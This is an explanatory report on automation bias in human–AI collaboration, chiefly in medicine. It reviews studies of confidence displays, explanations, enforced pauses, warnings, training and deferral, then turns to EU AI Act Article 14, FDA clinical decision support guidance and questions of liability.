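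A confidence score is most useful when people and the AI find different cases difficult. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people sensibly followed high-confidence answers more often than low-confidence ones. Their decisions did not improve, because they also struggled with the cases where the AI's confidence was low. Gor and colleagues cite a 2020 medical study by Tschandl and others in which AI assistance improved diagnosis more when it included confidence scores.

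Even specialists can accept a wrong AI answer that comes with an uncertainty score. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells and agreed with the AI in 12 of the 30 responses where it was wrong. Some of those wrong answers had low uncertainty scores, which would mislead anyone who trusted the scores.

A confidence score is easy to display, but a hospital has to keep checking it against outcomes. Cautious wording used in place of a score needs the same checks. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* reports that hedged answers made people accept less advice without making them more accurate.

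### Explaining the answer

Early experiments on explanations were discouraging. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 American clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. Advice from a deliberately biased AI lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points. When the AI also highlighted the parts of the X-ray it had based its answer on, their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops could be due to chance.

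Language models can give explanations in words, which may be easier to check. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 short cases with scans. One group worked without AI, and the other three got advice from GPT-4 as a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI (95% CI 5.3 to 19.2), 7.2 points more accurate than the single-diagnosis group, and 9.7 points more accurate than the list group.

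The table shows how often each group's final diagnosis matched the AI's. The ranges reflect whether the accompanying explanation was right or wrong.

| What the AI showed | AI's first diagnosis right | Matched when AI right | Matched when AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

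Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the AI's reasoning helped radiologists catch its errors. Their figures support this only when the reasoning is compared with a list of diagnoses. The first diagnosis on the list was wrong in more cases, and some of those cases may have been harder. Compared with a single diagnosis, the reasoning did not help radiologists reject wrong advice, but it did make them somewhat more likely to follow correct advice.

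The advice was also better, because asking a language model to reason in steps can improve its answer. Radiologists still did better with the step-by-step format in an analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was right. But the format made no significant difference in cases where the AI was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. Radiologists scored 94% on those cases with the reasoning and 90% with the single diagnosis. That comparison leaves out the cases where the format mattered most, so it doesn't rule out a benefit.

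These results are easier to reconcile if making advice more persuasive is a separate effect of explanations from helping people spot mistakes. In the work by Bansal and colleagues, the AI was about as accurate as the people using it, so following it more often helped little. GPT-4 was more accurate than the radiologists, so following it more often helped them, even if they were no better at spotting its mistakes.

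Explanations can also make advice easier to check, depending on the task. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. It also cites an experiment in which a partial solution reduced reliance on wrong answers, but a complete one reduced it more. If the AI writes that a mass contains calcium, a radiologist can quickly check that against the scan. A highlighted region shows her where to look but not what the AI concluded. That may be enough in a search task, where the question is whether anything is there. *Enhancing Intuitive Decision-Making and Reliance Through Human–AI Collaboration* (2025), a review of 84 studies, found that simple highlights prevented overreliance better than complex displays.

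Longer explanations also take time to read and can make people overconfident. GPT-4's reasoning averaged 189 words per case, three times as long as the single diagnosis. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations raised people's confidence without improving their accuracy. Participants had been told that the AI was right about 76% of the time, yet they scored only 49.8% after seeing its answers, so their main problem was probably underreliance.

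### Deciding before seeing the advice

An enforced pause gives people a chance to think before the AI influences them. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three versions of this pause with 199 online volunteers, who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce carbohydrates. Some had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some had to click a button to see it. Others saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. The AI was right 75% of the time.

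When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed its suggestion 64% of the time if they saw it at once and 48% if they saw it after a pause. The pause raised accuracy on these questions from 8% to 27%, but people without any AI got 49% right. Accuracy over all questions was almost the same, at 56% without the pause and 57% with it. From these figures, we can infer that the pause lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. With a gain of 19 points when the AI was wrong (g) and a loss of 5 points when it was right (h), the pause would have lowered overall accuracy if the AI had been wrong less than about a fifth of the time.

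People also found the systems with pauses more complex. These systems mainly helped people who enjoy demanding thought, even though the pauses were meant to protect those who would otherwise accept the AI's answer without thinking.

Professionals showed a similar trade-off. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start, and eight had to record their own answers before seeing it. On the findings where experts were most likely to agree on the truth, those who answered first were more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) but less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%).

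If these small differences are real, deciding first would improve accuracy only if the AI were wrong in more than a third of cases, and this AI was wrong in about 6%. The radiologists who decided first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's advice, or about 5% of the answers that conflicted with it. Deciding first took no extra time, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image.

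In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 70 American physicians diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4, either from the start or after making their own decisions. Physicians who could use the AI from the start scored 85%, compared with 82% for those who decided first, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those with the AI from the start scored 8.9 points higher (95% CI 1.1 to 16).

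Everett and colleagues also unexpectedly noticed that when physicians entered their own answers first, those answers seemed to influence the AI's analysis, which was supposed to be independent. A physician might then take the AI's agreement as a second opinion when it partly reflected the physician's own answer. A designer could prevent this by having the AI finish its analysis before it receives the physician's answer.

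Other tests also give mixed results. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), volunteers judged defendants' guilt, and wrong AI advice did more harm when it came before their own judgment. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians also deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion first. But *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three kinds of enforced pause failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, delaying the advice or making it optional could reduce overreliance, but people then missed or rejected more correct advice, and overall performance did not change.

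A pause before every case therefore makes most sense when the AI is often wrong or when following a wrong answer would be especially harmful. If the AI is accurate, it would be better to interrupt people only when its answer is doubtful.

### A traffic light for doubtful answers

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a warning of this kind. Qazi and colleagues gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which they could consult or ignore. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, plus a numerical rating and a coloured light for each recommendation.

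Physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be small or substantial. The score combines cases with right and wrong advice, so it doesn't show whether the physicians rejected more bad recommendations, accepted more good ones, or both.

The rating came from three language models made by different companies. The trial's registration lists them as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so one of the three was the adviser itself. Each model stated how confident it was in the recommendation, and the average determined the colour:

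- Red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests.
- Orange meant that it was above that accuracy but below 100%.
- Green meant that all three models were 100% confident.

Suppose ChatGPT's test accuracy is 85% and a recommendation contains an error. If the three models give the recommendation confidence scores of 90%, 60% and 45%, the average is 65% and the light is red. If the models share the mistake behind the error, their scores might be 95%, 95% and 98%. The physician then sees an orange light beside a reassuring average of 96%. If all three scores were 100%, the light would be green, which could make the physician more likely to accept the error than if there were no light.

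How often this happens depends on how far the models' mistakes overlap. If two models each miss 20% of errors, 4% of errors will get past both when their misses are independent, and 20% when they always miss the same ones. The trial probably made the signal look better than it would be in practice, because the researchers planted the errors, and GPT-5.1 could detect a flaw inserted into its advice more easily than its own mistakes.

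The trial also can't show which part of the warning worked, because everyone in the treatment group saw both the general accuracy figure and the light. The figure may have made the physicians more careful with every recommendation, which could do harm when most advice is right. The light could have helped them choose which recommendations to doubt, which would be more useful. Separating the two effects would take four groups: one shown neither part, one shown only the figure, one shown only the light, and one shown both.

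### Training and feedback

Planted errors still misled the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' earlier trial, even though they had received general training about AI. Training about one system's limits is more promising, but it can also make people distrust the wrong thing. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told 126 new volunteers whether the AI's confidence scores were too high, too low or about right. The volunteers then practised on ten photographs and learned after each one whether they were right.

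About three-quarters of people with a miscalibrated AI now recognised this, compared with about a quarter before. Among those whose AI was overconfident, misuse fell by about 10 points on the researchers' measure, but disuse rose by about 7, and their final accuracy did not clearly improve. They learned that the AI's confidence scores were too high, but they also lost trust in its answers, which were as accurate as in every other group. Better training might show people how to correct the scores, for example by reading 80% as 70%.

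Information about reliability can also increase reliance. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2008 experiment with an aid for identifying friendly and enemy forces. People who knew the aid's reliability trusted it and relied on it more than people who did not. In a 1994 experiment, information about an expert system improved people's estimates of its reliability but hardly changed their willingness to take its advice.

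There seems to be little direct evidence on whether practice with known AI failures helps. One encouraging sign is the demonstration in Ventura and colleagues' skin-lesion experiment, in which slight changes to an image altered the AI's result. In interviews for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, radiologists said they learned an AI's typical errors by using it and rechecked those findings more carefully. They may be right about those errors, but people who work with AI rarely learn about all its misses, so they may recognise only the errors that come to light.

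Feedback on a person's own reliance would show whether she tends to follow the AI too much or too little. A hospital could tell a radiologist what share of her correct answers she keeps when the AI wrongly contradicts her. But AI errors are too rare for this to work well in ordinary practice. Estimating this share to within about 10 percentage points can take 100 cases in which the AI wrongly contradicts her correct answer. If one mammogram in 200 is such a case, she would have to read 20,000, which takes 400 working days at 50 a day.

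A practice set could provide the same information much faster. She could read 400 old mammograms, including 100 on which the AI is known to have failed, in less than seven hours at a minute each. The set needs many cases in which the AI was right, or she would learn to reject everything the AI suggests. It would also have to measure A, the share of her own mistakes that she corrects when the AI is right. Even then, she might behave differently in the clinic, where AI failures are rarer and she doesn't think she is being tested.

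### Sending the case to somebody else

Another option, called learning to defer, is to let the system decide who handles each case. The AI answers the cases it is likely to get right and passes the rest to a person. In a milder version, the person decides every case, and the AI withholds its advice when it is unreliable.

Let p be the chance that the person is right about a case, a the chance that the AI is right, L the loss from an error and c the cost of the person's time. The system should pass the case to the person if

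p − a > c ÷ L

With the costs used earlier for checking an output, c is 50 and L is 10,000, so the person should take the case if they are more than half a percentage point more likely to be right. Suppose a screening programme has 1,000 cases of three kinds:

| Kind of case | Cases | AI right | Person right | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear image | 900 | 98% | 90% | AI |
| Last year's image needed | 60 | 70% | 85% | Person |
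| Blurred image | 40 | 60% | 55% | AI, unless a new image is possible |

The AI alone would get 948 cases right and the person alone 883. Following the rule gets 957 right, and the person reads only 60 cases. Sending the person every case in which the AI is unsure would require 100 readings and get 955 right, because the person is even worse than the AI at reading blurred images. The AI's confidence alone is therefore not enough to decide whether the AI or the person should handle a case.

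Estimating p is the hard part. A person's past record may not predict how well they will do when they see only difficult cases, and their skill at routine cases may fade. The system also cannot learn to use knowledge it never observes, as Nalisnick and colleagues' proof implies. If the person were right about only 60% of the cases that need last year's image, passing those cases on would reduce the total from 948 to 942.

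When an AI routes some cases to people, it doesn't influence their decisions on those cases, but nobody checks the cases it keeps. Overreliance then depends on the system's settings, and the people responsible have to check samples of the kept cases for it. When the AI withholds advice instead, a radiologist who sees no mark may assume that it found nothing, so the screen should show when it has declined to answer.

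A programme can also let the AI read first and have a person review the result. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision when an incorrect first opinion came from the AI rather than from a colleague. But final accuracy was lower when the AI read first (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold.

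### Which remedies have professionals tested at work?

| Remedy | Evidence from real work | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence displays | Risk scores in MASAI, as part of a package | Mostly volunteers |
| Explanations | Marks on images in MASAI and PRAIM, as part of a package | Volunteers, and clinicians with written cases or stored images |
| Deciding first | First look without marks in MASAI and PRAIM, as part of a package | Volunteers, veterinary radiologists with stored images, physicians with written cases |
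| Targeted warnings | Alerts about clinicians' own decisions in PRAIM and the Kenyan clinics | 72 physicians with written cases |
| Training | Used widely, but its effect on reliance is rarely measured | Mostly volunteers |
| Routing | Screening triage in MASAI, as part of a package | Simulations and mathematical models |

Routing has the strongest support from real-world use, because of the screening triage in the MASAI trial. But MASAI sorted women by their risk of cancer, not by a prediction of whether the AI or a radiologist would be right.

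The traffic light warned physicians that the AI might be wrong. Most warnings in use, such as PRAIM's safety net and the alerts in the Kenyan clinics, instead warn clinicians that they themselves might be wrong. Driver monitoring is closer to the traffic light because it warns people who have stopped supervising the automation, but it did not prevent the BlueCruise crashes.

Alerts can also appear effective because of who responds to them. *Enhancing Intuitive Decision-Making and Reliance Through Human–AI Collaboration* describes a hospital system called TREWS that warns of sepsis. Deaths were 18.7% lower in relative terms when clinicians confirmed its alerts within three hours than when they did not. This is an important result from real patients, but clinicians were not randomly assigned to respond quickly. Those who responded quickly may have had more time, or patients whose symptoms were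 easier to recognise.

A hospital that already uses AI could test one remedy at a time by switching it on in randomly chosen weeks. It would need to record each clinician's first answer, the AI's advice, the final decision and the eventual diagnosis. Giving a first answer forces clinicians to pause before they see the AI's advice, so the hospital would have to record it in weeks with and without the remedy.

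## Does a legal duty of human oversight prevent misplaced trust?

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, will soon require the makers of "high-risk" AI systems, including much medical software, to let people oversee those systems. Article 14 sets out this requirement and mentions automation bias by name.

### What Article 14 requires

The duty falls first on the provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, an official copy of the text as amended in July 2026, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify steps for the organisation that uses it (the deployer), or do both. The people who oversee the system must be able to:

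- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- "remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely on its output automatically or too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- stop it safely

Article 26 requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital that ordered its radiologists to accept every AI result would struggle to reconcile that order with the law.

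But Article 14 sets no standard for how many errors people must catch. A provider could try to satisfy the clause on automation bias with a few pages of training material, although the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial still followed planted errors after 20 hours of training. The EU has also softened a separate duty on training. The Act originally required companies to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, only requires them to take measures to support the development of that knowledge.

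### When it applies and what it leaves out

The amendment also delayed Article 14, because technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were late. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as dispatching emergency crews, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The 2028 date applies to most medical devices that use AI, according to Sánchez.

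| AI system | Does Article 14 apply? |
|---|---|
| Software that reads mammograms | From 2 August 2028 |
| AI meant to rank emergency calls or dispatch crews | From 2 December 2027 |
| Map meant only to estimate damage | Probably not |
| Partial driving automation | Not directly, but vehicle rules should eventually include similar requirements |
| AI used only for military purposes | No |

Whether the duty applies to a damage map depends on the purpose the provider intends. If the provider meant the map only for estimating damage and an agency uses it to dispatch crews, the agency may take on the provider's duties. The amendment also removed machinery, including many robots, from the Act's direct scope. The European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028.

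The exemption for older systems is a larger gap. Article 14 will apply to a mammography system that a company starts selling in July 2028 only if the company later changes its design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act does cover foreign companies that sell AI in the EU.

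### The American test

In the United States, a clinician's ability to check software's advice can exempt the software from regulation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate software as a medical device if it meets four criteria, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on January 29, explains:

1. The software does not analyse medical images or signals, such as the trace of a heartbeat.
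2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and treatment guidelines.
3. It supports a professional's decision and does not replace or direct their judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by explaining in plain language what the software is for, what data it needs and how they validated it. The software should also show the clinician when patient information is missing or unexpected.

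The FDA warns that automation bias grows when people must act urgently, so software for time-critical decisions fails the fourth criterion. For example, it does not intend to regulate certain software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease, but it would regulate a version that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours. The FDA has not made clear where "time-critical" begins, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

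The experiment by Rastogi and others supports the FDA's concern about time, but even the people who had longer to decide accepted a third of the wrong predictions. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' study were misled even with more than 12 minutes per case. The fourth criterion gives clinicians the chance to find an error, but they may still miss it.

Oddly, the criteria might also exempt a language model that suggests diagnoses from symptoms and test results, while mammography software remains regulated because it analyses images. Mammography software has some of the best evidence of benefit, whereas the evidence for such language models is much more mixed.

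### Do oversight rules make weak systems look safe?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies and argues that people often cannot provide the oversight these policies require, because they struggle to judge an algorithm's output and correct its mistakes. It also argues that the policies legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can adopt an algorithm it would otherwise have to reject by promising that a person will make the final decision. The agency and the vendor can then blame that person for mistakes.

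Suppose a hospital will accept harmful errors in at most 2% of cases, and an AI makes them in 4%. To make the system acceptable, a reviewer must catch at least half of the errors without adding new ones. If the law only requires a reviewer, the hospital can assume, without checking, that the reviewer does this.

*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that people trust accurate systems more and so notice fewer of their failures, which makes better AI harder to supervise. The post goes too far in claiming that Article 14 does not acknowledge such problems, since the article names automation bias, but the post is right that naming the problem doesn't solve it.

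Defenders of oversight can reply that people do catch some errors. The CLARKE researchers withheld the invalid damage map of Dekle Beach, and MASAI's radiologists recalled fewer than half of the women whom the AI placed in the top 1% of risk. Green's first objection is too strong as a general rule. But the people in both examples were specialists, and the CLARKE researchers were checking a system they had built.

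Oversight also keeps somebody answerable, which can make people more careful. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) had 181 students work with an automated aid in a flight simulation. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer problems that the aid failed to flag, and followed its wrong advice less often. However, they expected to answer for their decisions soon afterwards, while a doctor may face a complaint years later or never.

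The best reply to Green's objection is that a regulator can require a test of the oversight before anyone uses the system. Green largely agrees. He proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works, then submit the plan for public review. This would make effective oversight a condition for approval, which some systems would not meet.

### Who gets the blame?

It is fair to hold people answerable for harm only if they could have prevented it. Madeleine Elish (2019) argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* that blame for an accident tends to fall on the nearest person, even one who had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her analogy, the human operator absorbs the blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it.

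One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel led operators to believe a valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the command to close. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions where they had little practice because they usually relied on automation.

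Elish's argument doesn't mean that operators are never at fault. The BlueCruise driver in Philadelphia, for example, had been drinking. But investigators can identify an operator's failure and still ask the manufacturer and regulators to fix the system, as the NTSB did after the BlueCruise crashes.

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) argues that relying on a clinician to catch errors shifts responsibility from developers to doctors. In its example, a specialist examines a lump in a patient's thyroid and judges it to be a harmless cyst, but an AI flags it as probably cancer. If the specialist follows the AI and it is wrong, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrules it, she must document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may have missed a cancer if the AI was right.

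Sánchez explains that a doctor may be liable for misdiagnosis after following wrong AI advice, or for disregarding available information after rejecting correct advice. The law is also unsettled. BMJ Future Health (2026) cites a World Health Organization survey in which only four of 50 European member states had standards on who is liable when AI causes harm.

### What mock jurors think

Two American experiments suggest that liability could push doctors towards agreeing with AI. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, people judged the doctor less harshly for accepting its advice than for rejecting it. When the AI had recommended unusual care, they were not similarly lenient towards a doctor who rejected the advice and gave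 standard care.

Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, described to participants a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer. In the brain-bleed version, 73% of participants sided with the patient if an AI had flagged the bleed, 56% if the radiologist had used no AI, and 50% if the AI had also missed it. The difference between the last two figures could be due to chance.

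A radiologist who wanted to avoid lawsuits would therefore have a reason to follow every flag. In the earlier screening example, where one in 12 flagged women had cancer, she would recall 11 healthy women for each woman with cancer. Telling participants that half of the AI's alarms were false lowered the share who sided with the patient from 73% to 49% in the brain-bleed version, but made no clear difference in the cancer version. Courts might judge doctors more fairly if they were told how often the AI was wrong.

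Participants in both experiments read short descriptions and did not hear expert witnesses or deliberate with other jurors. The experiments also have limited relevance to England, where judges decide negligence claims without juries. Nobody has yet shown that fear of liability changes how doctors use AI.

### The first claims in England

NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor. Sánchez cites Daniel Sokol's September 2026 report of this in *The BMJ*. Naming AI in a claim does not show that it caused the harm or that the clinician relied on it too much.

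English courts generally ask whether a responsible body of medical opinion would support what the clinician did, and whether that opinion withstands logical scrutiny. NHS Resolution says no case has yet settled how this test applies to AI, and it tells clinicians always to check an AI result before using it to make a clinical decision. That advice suits AI that advises doctors, but doctors can't check cases that an AI triage system never shows them.

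NHS Resolution expects far more claims against NHS organisations than against AI developers. Its schemes cover negligence by staff who use AI, so the health service would normally pay the damages. But the Medical Protection Society, which represents doctors, warns that they could become a "liability sink" for AI's mistakes, according to the charity Patient Safety Learning.

Doctors can also face professional discipline. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, received eight complaints related to AI in 2025 and six in the first half of 2026. It closed six of the 2025 complaints at the first stage and investigated two, according to Patient Safety Learning. These numbers are too small to show whether doctors get into more trouble for following AI or for rejecting it.

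### What would a testable duty require?

A regulator could require a developer to measure how often people correctly overrule the system and how often they overrule it when it is right. Counting overrides alone isn't enough because, as Sánchez points out, an override rate near zero can mean that clinicians accept everything or that the AI is accurate. A high rate doesn't prove that clinicians are vigilant either.

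Suppose two hospitals each review 1,000 AI outputs with two possible answers, and 50 of the outputs are wrong:

| | Wrong outputs corrected | Right outputs overturned | Total overrides | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 30 of 50 | 38 of 950 | 68 | 58 |
| Hospital 2 | 45 of 50 | 23 of 950 | 68 | 28 |

Both hospitals overrule the AI equally often, but the first would have made fewer errors by accepting every output. A regulator would also have to weigh how serious the errors were.

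The test should use the people who will do the job and give them the time they will have on the job. It should include errors the AI has made, but few enough that people don't become suspicious. If 50 clinicians each reviewed 200 cases, including two with wrong AI outputs, the test would include 100 encounters with an error while keeping errors rare for each clinician. The developer would have to repeat the test after a major update.

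Neither Article 14 nor the FDA's guidance requires or recommends this measurement. The FDA comes closest by noting that developers may sometimes need usability testing to show that clinicians can review a recommendation independently. The agency has separately recommended studies that compare how well readers interpret medical images with and without software that marks suspicious areas. Those studies measure average accuracy, which can improve even if readers follow more of the AI's errors.

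Rules in Britain may also change. The government has accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on regulating AI in healthcare, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026).

The EU could introduce such a test without rewriting Article 14, which already requires that people can oversee a system "effectively". The delayed technical standards could define "effectively" by setting a minimum share of wrong outputs that people must catch and a maximum share of right ones that they may overturn.
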